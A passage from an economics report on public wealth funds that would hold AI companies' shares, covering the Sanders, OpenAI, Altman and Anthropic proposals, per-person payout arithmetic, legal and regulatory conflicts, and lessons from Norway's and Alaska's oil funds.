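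A proposal for taxi drivers avoids some of these problems by charging the company that introduces driverless taxis. In ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*, Delilah Rothenberg of the Predistribution Initiative, a non-profit, describes "Driver Equity Transition Stakes". The company would have to pay part of its fares, for example 15%, into a trust as a condition of its operating permit. Drivers would govern the trust, which would divide the money among current income, shares in the taxi platform and diversified investment accounts.

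If driverless taxis took $1 billion a year in fares in a city with 30,000 displaced drivers, 15% would come to $5,000 a year per driver. Nobody would have to prove which machine replaced which driver, and drivers who were never employees would qualify. The diversified accounts would protect drivers if the taxi company failed. But the company would owe the money even in years when it lost money, and passengers might pay part of it through higher fares. A city can require this because taxis need its permission to operate, whereas a bookkeeping agent usually needs no permit. People who would have become drivers later would get nothing unless the trust admitted them.

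Joseph Blasi, a longtime advocate of employee ownership, now also wants as many citizens as possible to have "homestead stakes" in AI companies and in the software, data and infrastructure behind them. In ImpactAlpha's *Joseph Blasi*, he proposes providing these stakes through permanent state and federal funds, which could also reach people without an employer.

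## Public funds that would hold AI companies' shares

Public wealth funds usually invest a government's surplus revenues, as Schena (2026) explains. The US government has no surplus to invest, so recent American proposals would get the shares from companies through a tax, a donation or a deal.

| | Source of the shares | Who votes them | What people get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's American Equity Fund | A yearly 2.5% levy on large companies, plus a land tax | Not specified | Cash and shares every year | A 2021 essay, with no bill |
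| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Donations from AI companies | Not settled | Possibly direct payments | Talks reported in mid-2026 |
| Sanders's bill | Half of each large AI company, once | The fund | Direct payments, later public services | In the Senate, not passed |
| White House plan | Stakes in leading AI companies | No details | No details | Under discussion in mid-2026 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic | Probably nobody, while the fund holds them | Whatever Anthropic decides to give | Announced in October 2026, subject to shareholders' approval |

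### Altman's American Equity Fund

Sam Altman proposed the American Equity Fund in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. The fund would distribute both to every adult citizen. Altman valued American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at about $30 trillion, so the two taxes would have raised $2 trillion a year at the time, or $8,000 for each of 250 million adults. He expected both values to roughly double in a decade and, after allowing for the taxes to lower prices, estimated that each adult would then receive about $13,500 a year.

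That is far more than the later proposals would pay, because the levy covers land and every large company, whatever its business, and because the fund gives away the shares it collects. If a fund passes on $100 of shares, the citizen has $100, but if it keeps the shares and pays out a 5% return, the citizen gets $5 a year. The cost to existing owners is also high, as with the 2% levy that Gardels describes. Altman suggested a constitutional amendment to limit the tax rate, so that voters couldn't keep raising their own payments.

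### OpenAI's offer and the White House talks

OpenAI's proposal of April 2026 is much less demanding of companies. AI developers would donate shares to a Public Wealth Fund, which could pay citizens directly. Industry estimates of the donation range from 1% to 5% (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had discussed the idea with White House officials for more than a year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. In July, Altman was reportedly suggesting that the leading AI companies each give 5% (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, citing the *Financial Times*).

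Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, gives OpenAI's value as $850 billion. At that value, a 5% stake would be worth $42.5 billion. If the fund sold the whole stake and divided the money equally, each of 343 million Americans would receive a single payment of $124.

The government could acquire donated shares without spending public money, but the shares would need a legal owner. Fortune reports that the administration would probably have to ask Congress for permission to hold shares in private companies, or use a government-affiliated body instead.

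President Trump said in early June that the government might take direct stakes in AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic wasn't taking part in OpenAI's plan at the time, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Later that month, Trump talked of making Americans rich this way and suggested that they would like AI better if they benefited from its success (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had published no details by July.

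In August 2025, the administration converted about $8.9 billion of public grants into a stake of nearly 10% in Intel, the chip maker. Any gain on those shares goes to the government, and citizens receive no dividends from them. A government stake in OpenAI would work the same way unless Congress passed a law to pay citizens.

### Sanders's bill

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825), would require the largest AI companies to make a one-time transfer of 50% of their stock to a public fund run by a seven-member commission. The fund would vote the shares and make payments to the public as its value grew.

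In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders justifies this by arguing that developers trained their models on books, songs, code and conversations without permission or payment. He wants the government to have as many board seats as the other shareholders, so that it could block decisions that harm people. The fund would begin with direct payments and later help pay for health care, education and housing. The bill hasn't become law, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

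The simplest way to give the fund half of a company is for the company to issue it as many new shares as already exist. Since the company receives nothing in return, each old share loses about half its value. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November 2026, their second day of trading. The transfer would reduce the value of each to about $44 and cut Amazon's stake from roughly 14.6% to 7.3%. All existing shareholders would lose the same proportion, including employees and pension savers as well as billionaires.

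A public fund with half of a company's shares could have less than half of the votes. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that Anthropic's seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Ordinary Class A shares have the other 49.9%, so a fund with half of those would have about 25%. That vote elects only three of the seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. To give the fund equal board representation, Congress would have to override these rules as well as transfer the shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely under the present arrangement.

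A donor could also give non-voting shares. Amazon and Google own Anthropic's Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote on general matters. If OpenAI gave similar shares, its 5% might bring the public some income but no control over the company.

The public's half would also shrink whenever a company sold new shares to raise money. Anthropic sold nearly $120 billion of shares in November through its stock market listing and a private sale to seven technology companies. Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. A fund that owned half the company before the sales would have owned about 46% afterward, though the company would have had much more cash.

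### Why Anthropic's fund gives citizens no ownership

Anthropic announced its own fund on 18 October 2026. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the fund, subject to a shareholder vote, and lets the board add another 2% for every 50% the company's value rises above a set baseline.

Anthropic's first trade, at $111.50 a share, valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). At $88.91 a share, the company was therefore worth about $1.6 trillion and the 5% about $80 billion, nearly 13 times what the Dells pledged to children's accounts.

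The fund's stake could also grow, because the board can raise it, though it doesn't have to, each time the company's value passes another 50% step. If the company reached ten times its baseline value, the stake could be as high as 15% or 41%, depending on how the steps are measured. The company would have passed five steps if each is 50% above the previous one, or 18 if each is half of the original baseline.

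But the fund is a limited liability company that belongs entirely to Anthropic, not to the public. The Business Journal's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes it as "a new entity within the company". Anthropic controls the shares until it gives them, or the money from selling them, to somebody else. American company law generally bars a company from voting its own shares, including those it holds through a subsidiary, so the fund's shares probably carry no vote until then.

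Under Anthropic's proposal, citizens would not have an owner's rights. Nobody outside the company could demand a payment, sell a stake or leave one to their children, and a person whom the fund passed over would have no grounds to complain. A week after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* reported that the recipients and governance were still undecided. The fund would be philanthropy, which ranks lowest in Trammell and Ho's order of control.

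The fund may still do a lot of good. Anthropic mentions large donations to non-profits and "direct distributions to specific populations", and rules out using the shares for lobbying or political giving. It says the fund might address, for example, AI's effect on workers. If the fund gave all $80 billion to a million people who had lost their jobs to AI, each would get $80,000, while an equal payment to every American would be about $233. A company that chooses the recipients can help those who need it most, but it can also change its plans.

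### What a fund would pay each person

A fund's yearly payment to each person is its value multiplied by the fraction it pays out each year, divided by the number of people. The table assumes a 5% payout and valuations of $850 billion for OpenAI and $1.6 trillion for Anthropic. It shows how the payment changes if share prices halve or rise tenfold.

| Fund's holding | Value | Per American | If prices halve | If prices rise tenfold | If shared worldwide, at today's prices |
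|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $43 billion | $6 | $3 | $62 | $0.26 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $123 billion | $18 | $9 | $179 | $0.74 |
| Half of OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.2 trillion | $179 | $89 | $1,790 | $7 |
| A much broader fund | $7 trillion | $1,020 | $510 | $10,200 | $42 |

The donations that companies have discussed would give each person enough for a couple of takeaway meals a year. Paying each person about $1,000 a year would require a $7 trillion fund that pays out 5%, or $350 billion, annually. If the government built the fund by taking half of each company, those companies would have to be worth $14 trillion in total, nearly six times the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic. The fund would probably have to include companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, for which AI is only one of several businesses. Sanders concedes that a large public stake in such a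 company is complicated.

Even $7 trillion is small next to what people earn from work. American employers paid about $15.7 trillion in wages and benefits in 2025, some 45 times the $350 billion. A fund that replaced all of it at a 5% payout would need:

$15.7 trillion ÷ 0.05 = $314 trillion

That is almost five times the value of the shares American households own outside their retirement accounts. Replacing a tenth of the wage bill would still take about $31 trillion.

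The fund does not need to replace every wage today, and AI companies would be worth far more if AI ever did most of the work. But even a tenfold rise in their share prices would increase the $7 trillion fund's payout to only $3.5 trillion, or 22% of the 2025 wage bill. The companies would then be worth $140 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. That payout would be a substantial income, but share prices would rise that far only if these companies kept the gains from AI despite competition.

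A 5% payout may also be optimistic, because share prices in this industry mostly reflect profits that investors expect later. Mowshowitz titles his section on payments to shareholders "There Will Be No Dividends". He gives Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. At that rate, Anthropic would make about $7.4 billion in operating profit a year, less than 0.5% of the company's value. If it paid all of that to shareholders and the public owned half the shares, each American would get $11 a year.

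The fund would have to sell shares to make up the difference. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, a 50% stake in a company would fall to about 25% after 14 years. The payments would shrink unless the share price rose by at least 5% a year, and the public would lose voting power as the fund sold its shares.

### People outside the United States

The American proposals would pay only Americans. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses a job to an American company's AI agent would get nothing from Sanders's fund, even though the wages saved may end up in the profits the fund collects. This fits awkwardly with his argument that AI is a product of the accumulated knowledge of mankind and that its wealth "must benefit humanity". Much of the text that trained the models also came from abroad. Sharing the $7 trillion fund with everyone in the world would cut the payment from $1,020 to $42. A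 US senator would find that hard to defend to voters, but $42 would matter much more to a poor family in Malawi than $1,020 does to most Americans.

Now that Anthropic is on the stock market, other governments can buy its shares for their citizens, but few have the money to buy much. The Congressional Research Service mentions a British fund of £500 million, launched in 2026 to support domestic AI start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI. The whole fund amounts to about £7 per resident and would buy roughly 0.04% of Anthropic. China's government has invested in AI companies for more than a decade, often in return for a say in their decisions. Neither programme pays citizens a dividend. A country with few savings and no AI companies would gain more from a foreign donor, such as Anthropic's fund, if the donor chose to support that country.

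### A tax or a taking?

The first legal objection to Sanders's bill is that the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. Courts don't normally treat taxes as takings, which is presumably why Sanders calls the transfer a 50% tax that companies pay in stock. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge the transfer.

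An AI company told to hand over 50% of its stock to a public fund could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) to argue that it was owed compensation. That case concerned a scheme that made raisin growers set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% of it in one year. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking and required compensation, even though the growers kept a claim on part of the proceeds.

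Calling the transfer a tax raises another problem, because the Constitution requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes among the states by population, unless they are taxes on income. A tax on the ownership of shares could well count as direct, and dividing a tax on a few Californian companies by state population would be absurd. The bill's defenders might answer that it taxes the business of developing AI, and that such a tax needn't be divided this way. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court avoided deciding how far Congress can go in taxing property whose owner hasn't sold it, so the outcome of a legal challenge is uncertain.

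Congress could avoid most of these questions by paying for the shares. At current prices, half of OpenAI and Anthropic would cost about $1.2 trillion. Congress could also collect cash instead of shares, or ask for a stake in return for subsidies, as the administration did with Intel. A truly voluntary donation would raise none of these questions, but a donation of 5% of a company would be only a tenth of the stake Sanders wants.

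Investors object that the transfer could discourage investment, a concern that Stanciuc (2026) lists alongside property rights in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*. In theory, a one-time levy on existing shares has no effect on new investment, because new investors don't pay it, but they would have to believe that Congress, having taken half the shares once, would never take more. AI companies need a lot of outside money, and if investors feared a second transfer, they would pay less for new shares or invest in companies abroad. A modest levy with a rate fixed in advance would cause less fear.

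### The government as owner and regulator

A government that owns AI companies would also have to regulate them. Suppose a safety agency delays a new Anthropic model and the share price falls by 10%. If the public owned half the company, its fund would lose about $80 billion, or $233 per American, and the agency's officials would be aware of that loss. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes that the OpenAI talks raised this conflict of interest. With a 5% stake in OpenAI, a 10% fall in its share price would cost the public only about $12 per person.

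Sanders sees the two roles as complementary, because votes and board seats would let the government stop something dangerous faster than a new law or a lawsuit would. This could work if the commissioners cared more about safety than about the fund's value. But their job under the bill also includes producing payments for the public, and many voters would notice a smaller cheque sooner than a harm that never happened. Elections could also change who appoints the commissioners, and a president who controlled half the votes in every large AI company would have a lot of power over what their models do.

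Governments can reduce the conflict by separating the fund from the regulator and giving the fund non-voting shares. That would stop the fund from running companies, but the government would still gain when they did well. It already does to some extent, because it taxes their profits.

A fund that owned half of every leading developer would earn more if those developers stopped competing and raised their fees. In the bookkeeping example, a single developer could charge $37 for a licence that costs $1 when several compete. Citizens would get some of the extra money back as dividends, but shopkeepers would pay all of it, and the private owners of the other half would gain as much as the public. The government might also review a merger between two companies it partly owned less strictly, or favour those companies over a start-up when buying software.

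### Shares in return for light regulation

A company might also give shares because it expects something in return. If OpenAI is worth $850 billion, donating 5% of it would mean giving away $42.5 billion. Its other owners would still come out ahead if the gift helped prevent a rule that would have lowered the company's value by more than 5%, such as a long compulsory delay before each release. The gift could benefit them in this way without an explicit promise from anyone.

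There is no public evidence of such a bargain, and OpenAI may believe that people should share in the gains. Anthropic has also supported national funds with stakes in AI. Still, many Americans are suspicious of AI companies' motives. In a June 2026 Verasight poll, 43% thought the companies' proposals for regulating AI were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

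Congress could make a deal less likely by passing a law that requires every company above a given size to give the same percentage of its shares, with nothing offered in exchange. But giving would then be compulsory, which raises the constitutional questions again.

### What happens if AI is a bubble

Shares in AI companies could lose much of their value. The Congressional Research Service describes American share prices in August 2026 as historically high. Anthropic's shares fell by a fifth between the first trade on 19 November and the close the next day, which cut the value of a 5% stake by about $20 billion.

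Anthropic has also promised to spend roughly $900 billion over the coming years, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to Zinner. That is about 13 times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. If customers don't appear fast enough, suppliers will have a claim on the company's money before shareholders, including the public. Spreading the fund across the industry would only partly reduce this risk, because the companies own and supply one another. Google and Nvidia both hold shares in Anthropic and sell it chips or computing capacity.

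How much this matters depends on how the fund got its shares. If companies donated them, taxpayers have no money at risk, and the worst result is a dividend of zero. If the government borrowed $1.2 trillion to buy them, it would still owe that money after a crash. In either case, people might have come to rely on the payments, which would fall in the same slump that cost some of them their jobs.

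If AI succeeds, the fund would insure people against automation, as Cannon's technology index would. But it would be a poor substitute for unemployment benefit, which doesn't shrink when share prices fall.

### The poll

In July 2026, news outlets reported that 69% of Americans wanted AI companies to hand over half their stock. The figure comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which polled 1,690 adults from the company's online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. A random half of the respondents saw a version of the question that named Sanders, and the rest saw one that mentioned only "a Senator".

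According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 69% of the 849 people who saw the proposal without Sanders's name supported a law that would make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public" (21% strongly and 48% somewhat). Among the 841 who saw his name, support was 64%, a difference small enough to be chance. The difference was larger among Republicans, whose support was 59% without the name and 48% with it. Without the name, 82% of Democrats and 77% of independents supported the law.

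The idea is popular well beyond Sanders's usual supporters, but the support may be shallow. More than two-thirds of those in favour supported it only "somewhat", and the question had no "not sure" option. When Verasight offered such an option on another question, 56% said they didn't know enough to choose between the government and Anthropic as a judge of whether a model was safe. In the same survey, 81% wanted the federal government to be able to block the release of a risky AI system, so many respondents must have favoured making the government both owner and regulator, perhaps without having thought about the conflict between those roles.

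The wording also favored the proposal. It described the fund as belonging to the public and left out existing shareholders, government votes on company boards, the chance of a crash and how much each person would receive. Support might have been lower if people had known that a half stake in OpenAI and Anthropic would pay each of them about $180 a year.

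## What Norway's and Alaska's funds show

Supporters of a public fund for AI shares often point to Norway and Alaska, whose governments have invested oil revenue in shares and bonds that belong to the whole population. Norway spends the returns through the state budget and pays no individual dividend, while Alaska pays residents a dividend every year and spends the rest on public services.

| | Norway | Alaska |
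|---|---|---|
| Latest value in 2026 | $2.4 trillion | $91.9 billion |
| Value per resident | $430,000 | $124,000 |
| Yearly withdrawal | $64 billion | $4 billion |
| Withdrawal per resident | $11,400 | $5,400 |
| Regular dividend in 2026 | None | $1,000 |
| Limit on withdrawals | 3% of the fund, averaged over time | 5% of the fund's average value over five years |

The Norwegian figures are converted at nine kroner to the dollar. The United States would need a fund of nearly $150 trillion, more than the world's annual economic output, to match Norway's fund per resident.

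### How Norway's fund works

The Norwegian state owns the oil and gas under its part of the North Sea. It collects most of the profit through a 78% tax on oil companies, direct stakes in the fields and its majority holding in the oil company Equinor. All the net revenue goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, which has invested it abroad since 1996. Investing abroad stops the money from pushing up Norwegian wages and prices.

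Each year Norway's government withdraws enough from its oil fund to cover the gap between its spending and its non-oil revenue. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026* forecast that 521 billion kroner of oil revenue would go into the fund that year and 452 billion would be withdrawn. The fund would also collect about 461 billion kroner in interest and dividends, so it could cover the withdrawal without selling anything. A fund that held only shares in AI developers couldn't cover withdrawals this way while the developers pay no dividends.

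Under a rule Norway adopted in 2001, the government should spend, over time, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, so that the fund keeps its value for later generations. The finance ministry first estimated that return at 4% and lowered the estimate to 3% from the 2018 budget. In normal years it aims to spend about 2.7% of the fund, because it expects to spend more in recessions and to cut spending only slowly when the fund loses value.

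The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Revised National Budget* (2026) puts spending under the rule at 579 billion kroner for 2026, or 2.7% of the fund. This is more than the forecast withdrawal, mainly because the rule excludes a one-off rise in tax revenue. The government has proposed 608 billion kroner for 2027, again 2.7%, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). At that rate, the $7 trillion AI fund in the previous section would pay each American about $550 a year instead of $1,020.

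The fund pays for more than a quarter of the government's spending, so Norway's budget now depends heavily on share prices. At the end of June 2026, shares made up 72% of the fund, and 53% of its investments were in the United States, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Positive return on the fund's investments* (2026). The fund returned 9.4% in the first half of the year, helped particularly by Asian technology shares. It lost 0.5% in the third quarter and was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026).

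Norwegians therefore already own part of the AI industry and share its risks. If the fund's shares fell by 40%, the fund would lose about 29% of its value. Spending 2.7% of the remainder each year would eventually reduce annual spending by about 170 billion kroner, or about 8% of the 2026 budget. The rule lets the government spread the cuts over several years.

### How Alaska's fund works

Alaskans voted in 1976 to put the Permanent Fund into the state constitution, as oil companies prepared to pump from Prudhoe Bay, a huge field on state land. At least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar income from minerals must go into the fund. It started with $734,000 and was worth $91.9 billion by the end of June 2026, after a return of 12.42% in a year (Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026)).

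The constitution protects only part of this money. The state can invest the fund's principal but can't spend it. Investment profits go into a separate earnings reserve, which legislators can spend by a simple majority. Unless the state moves some of the profits into the principal, inflation gradually reduces what the principal can buy. The fund earned $8.2 billion in the year to June 2026, but the state moved none of it into the principal for the second year running, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026).

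Under a 2018 law, the state can withdraw 5% of the fund's average value over five years each year. The state took $3.8 billion in the year to June 2026, about two-thirds of the revenue legislators could spend as they liked, and $4.0 billion for the following year (Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026)). The dividend comes out of the same money that pays for schools, police and roads.

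A 1982 law sets the dividend by a formula. The state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21% of the total, and divides half of that among the residents who qualify:

dividend = 0.5 × 0.21 × five years' net income ÷ number of recipients

If the fund had earned $23 billion over five years and 660,000 people qualified, each would get about $3,660, close to what the formula gave in 2026. Children receive the same amount as adults. People generally qualify if they lived in Alaska for all of the previous calendar year and intend to stay.

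### Does the dividend stop people working?

In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu examined whether Alaska's dividend affected jobs. They used synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the dividend. They built a weighted mix of other states that had closely matched Alaska before the first payment in 1982, then compared Alaska with that mix up to 2014. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, they repeated the exercise for other states, which had no dividend.

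Alaska's employment rate differed from the mix's by only about 0.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But the share of people who worked part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher in Alaska, an increase of 17%. Some people may have cut their hours, while others may have taken a part-time job when they otherwise wouldn't have worked.

Jones and Marinescu suggest that the dividend also creates jobs, because people spend it in local shops and restaurants, and that these jobs offset the work some people give up. The money comes from oil and investments mostly outside Alaska, so it adds to local spending without a matching tax on Alaskans. A national AI fund that took shares from American companies would make their American shareholders poorer, so the boost to jobs would probably be smaller.

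The study has only about five years of data from before the dividend, and during those years Alaska was going through an oil boom that few other states shared. It is good evidence against a large fall in employment, but it could have missed a small one.

### Poverty, spending, crime and health

The dividend reduces poverty. Matthew Berman measured its effect on Alaska Native people in *Resource rents, universal basic income, and poverty among Alaska's Indigenous peoples* (2018). Many families don't report the dividend in census surveys, especially their children's payments, so Berman corrected for this before comparing poverty rates with and without the money. In rural areas, the dividend reduced the poverty rate among Alaska Native people from about 28% to 22%, though the effect had shrunk over time. In an earlier report, Berman and Random Reamey estimated that it kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans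 out of poverty each year. These calculations assume that people would have earned the same without the dividend, which fits what Jones and Marinescu found.

In *Excess Sensitivity of High-Income Consumers* (2018), Lorenz Kueng used bank and card records from a personal finance website to study how people spend the money. He found that households spent an average of 25 cents of each dividend dollar on services and everyday goods within three months. Better-off households spent the largest share, and those with high incomes and plenty of savings spent more than half. Economists usually expect such people to spread predictable income over the year, but Kueng reckons they lose very little by not doing so, because the dividend is small compared with their income.

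Brett Watson, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer studied police records from Anchorage, Alaska's largest city, in *Universal Cash and Crime* (2020). They found that incidents involving drugs or alcohol rose 14% on the day after the payment and were 10% higher over the next four weeks. Property crime fell by 8%, and violent crime didn't change. Over a whole year the effects were small, and the extra incidents cost a tiny fraction of the money paid out.

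The evidence on health is also mixed. William Evans and Timothy Moore found that deaths among urban Alaskans rose by about 13% in the week the state paid the dividend, part of a wider pattern in which deaths increase just after people are paid. But Wankyo Chung, Hyungserk Ha and Beomsoo Kim found that an extra $1,000 raised average birth weight by about 18 grams and reduced the number of underweight babies by around 14%. The average gain is about half a percent of a baby's weight, but it was larger for mothers with less education. The birth-weight result is less certain than the result for deaths because it compares years with large and small dividends, and other things also changed between those years.

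### Why these studies can't show what happens without wages

A dividend of $1,000 or $2,000 is about one to two weeks' pay for someone who earns $60,000 a year. Few people could leave a job because of it, so it's not surprising that employment barely changed. A payment of $30,000 a year might lead many more people to stop working, and multiplying the Alaskan results by 20 or 30 wouldn't predict how many.

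Larger payments could also bring different benefits. Receiving $30,000 might let a family move to a better home or someone leave a violent relationship, but $1,000 usually wouldn't pay for either. Trials of cash payments funded in other ways have given people more money, but only for a few years. Alaska's payments have continued for over four decades, so people can plan on receiving something, though not a particular amount.

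The studies measure the effects of a bonus in Alaska, where most adults still have jobs. They don't show how people would live or spend their time if AI had taken most of the paid work.

### How Alaska's dividend fell below the formula

Alaska followed its dividend formula for more than 30 years, until oil prices collapsed and left the state with a large budget deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the money for the dividend, so each person got $1,022 instead of about $2,050.

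State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, arguing that the 1982 law required the state to pay the full amount. In 2017 Alaska's Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. It held that the dividend must go through the annual budget like other spending, so legislators have to approve the money and the governor can veto it. The constitutional amendment of 1976 protects the principal but doesn't guarantee anyone a dividend.

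Legislators haven't repealed the formula, but they have not followed it since then, as Must Read Alaska's *House Democrats pass operating budget, governor expected to veto education spending package* points out. Instead they negotiate an amount each year. The payment rose to $3,284 in 2022, an election year with high oil prices, and fell to $1,312 in 2023. In 2025 it was $1,000, the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation.

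The 2026 negotiations produced several very different figures. The costs of the first three come from Sabbatini's *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget*.

| | Payment per person | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's budget, using the formula | $3,650 | $2.4 billion |
| House of Representatives | $1,500 | $992 million |
| Senate | $1,000 | $674 million |
| Final budget | $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs | About $810 million |

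The House had first considered a dividend of about $3,800, which required nearly $1.5 billion from the state's savings. Three minority Republicans joined the majority to remove it, according to KYUK's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). One of them, Jeremy Bynum, said the state couldn't afford it. A budget that draws on those savings needs a three-quarters vote in each chamber, so legislators can pass a small dividend much more easily than a large one.

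The dividend also competed with schools for state money. The House's $1,500 dividend would have cost $318 million more than the Senate's $1,000, and that difference was more than twice the $144 million that the final budget added for education. Legislators could afford the $200 energy payment only because the war in Iran had pushed up oil prices. Nearly 600,000 people were due to receive the combined $1,200 from 1 October (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026)). Under the formula, a family of four would have received $14,600 instead of $4,800.

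Alaska has no state income tax and partly makes up for it by holding back dividend money. Everyone gives up the same amount, about $2,450 in 2026, which is roughly 12% of income for someone with $20,000 and 1.2% for someone with $200,000. Keithley (2026) argues in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response* that cutting the dividend hurts middle- and lower-income families most, because they have little other income from investments. In 2024, US households in the middle fifth by income averaged about $1,300 from interest, dividends and rent, while those in the top fifth averaged about $10,200. But poorer families also rely more on public schools and other services, and some would lose more from cuts to those than from a smaller dividend.

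Walker ran for governor again in 2026 and proposed ending the dividend with a final payment of $10,000 (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). That equals ten years of dividends at the current amount, but less than three years at the amount the formula would pay. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, who won the election, wants to amend the part of the constitution that covers the fund. Keithley (2026), in *The fiscal amendment*, wants the amendment to also guarantee a dividend, as a bipartisan group of legislators recommended in 2021.

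Norway has avoided an annual fight over the size of a dividend because its fund does not pay one to individuals. Its spending rule is a guideline without constitutional protection, and it works because most parties have continued to support it.

### Funds that ran out or stopped growing

Nauru, a Pacific island with around 10,000 people, had some of the world's richest phosphate deposits and put part of the revenue into a trust for when the phosphate ran out. The trust was worth about A$1.3 billion in 1991, or A$130,000 per person. The government borrowed heavily against its wealth and invested in hotels, office towers and a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks. By 2002 only about A$138 million remained, and creditors later seized much of the country's property abroad.

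Alberta, an oil-rich Canadian province, lost its chance less dramatically. It set up a savings fund in 1976, the same year as Alaska, and at first put in 30% of its revenue from oil and other resources. It halved that share in the early 1980s and stopped deposits in 1987. For years it also spent the fund's income on public services, so inflation reduced the fund's real value.

An AI fund could fail in the same ways. A government could make it rescue a struggling company, or spend its capital in a recession. Norway's fund makes such rescues harder by investing only abroad, publishing every holding and owning no more than 10% of the voting shares in any company. An American AI fund couldn't invest only abroad, because most of the companies it is meant to own are American.

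### How AI differs from oil

Alaska and Norway owned their oil before anyone drilled for it. They could set terms for companies that wanted it, so they didn't have to take anything from existing shareholders. AI companies already have private owners, so a government that wants a share has to tax, pay or persuade them.

Much of the profit from oil is economic rent, income above what is needed to keep an asset in use. Suppose a barrel costs $40 to find and pump, including the profit that investors require, and sells for $75. The government can take most of the other $35 and the company will still pump the oil. AI companies' profits are harder to divide in this way. A developer might earn $35 above the cost of running a model, but $30 of that may only recover what it spent on training the model. If the government took most of the $35, investors wouldn't pay for the next model.

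Norway has partly solved this problem for oil exploration, which is also expensive and risky. Through deductions and refunds, the state bears roughly the same share of the companies' investment costs as it takes of their profits. A similar tax on AI would discourage investment much less than a tax that took a share of the profits without sharing the costs. But the public would have to put in money first. At Norway's rate of 78%, the US government's share of the nearly $600 billion projected for American AI infrastructure in 2026 would have been about $470 billion, and it would have lost most of that if the industry failed to make a profit.

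Unlike an oil field, an AI developer can move, at least by training its next model in another country. This limits what one government can take, though perhaps less than companies suggest. Data centres are hard to move once built, and a company that leaves still wants to sell to American customers. Governments also control some scarce resources that AI companies need locally, such as public land and connections to the electricity grid. They could charge for these much as Alaska charges for drilling rights, but the income would probably be far less than half the AI industry's profits.

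### The public's claim on AI

Some advocates reply that AI also comes from something the public owns. In Capita's *The New Commons* (2025), Jay Chaudhary compares an AI dividend to Alaska's. He argues that developers train their models on public data and rely on infrastructure that public money helps pay for. He also expects AI systems to do more and more to improve themselves. He thinks that if the ten-millionth round of automated improvement produces something enormously valuable, no single person or company can claim to deserve all of it.

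Others add that governments paid for much of the research behind AI. Chaudhary sets this argument aside, but it is probably easier to document than his own, since public agencies in the United States and Canada funded work on neural networks for decades before it was profitable. But public research also led to the internet and many medicines, so the argument may justify taxing every company that benefits from such research. That is a reason for a broad fund or a general tax rather than one aimed at AI.

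The argument from data has a different weakness. Training a model on a book doesn't use up the book, whereas Alaska has less oil after each sale. The book also has an author, who may have a better claim to payment than the public does. Still, no developer could have built its models without a vast amount of human writing, and most of the writers were paid nothing for its use.

AI systems that do research to improve themselves still need chips and electricity, and the investors who pay for these will expect a return, but that return could be much less than the whole profit. If AI systems one day make discoveries at little cost, and a few companies can charge a lot for them because nobody else has the models, much of those companies' income would be rent in the same sense as Alaska's $35. The comparison with oil would then be much stronger than it is now, while developers are still raising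 money to cover their costs.

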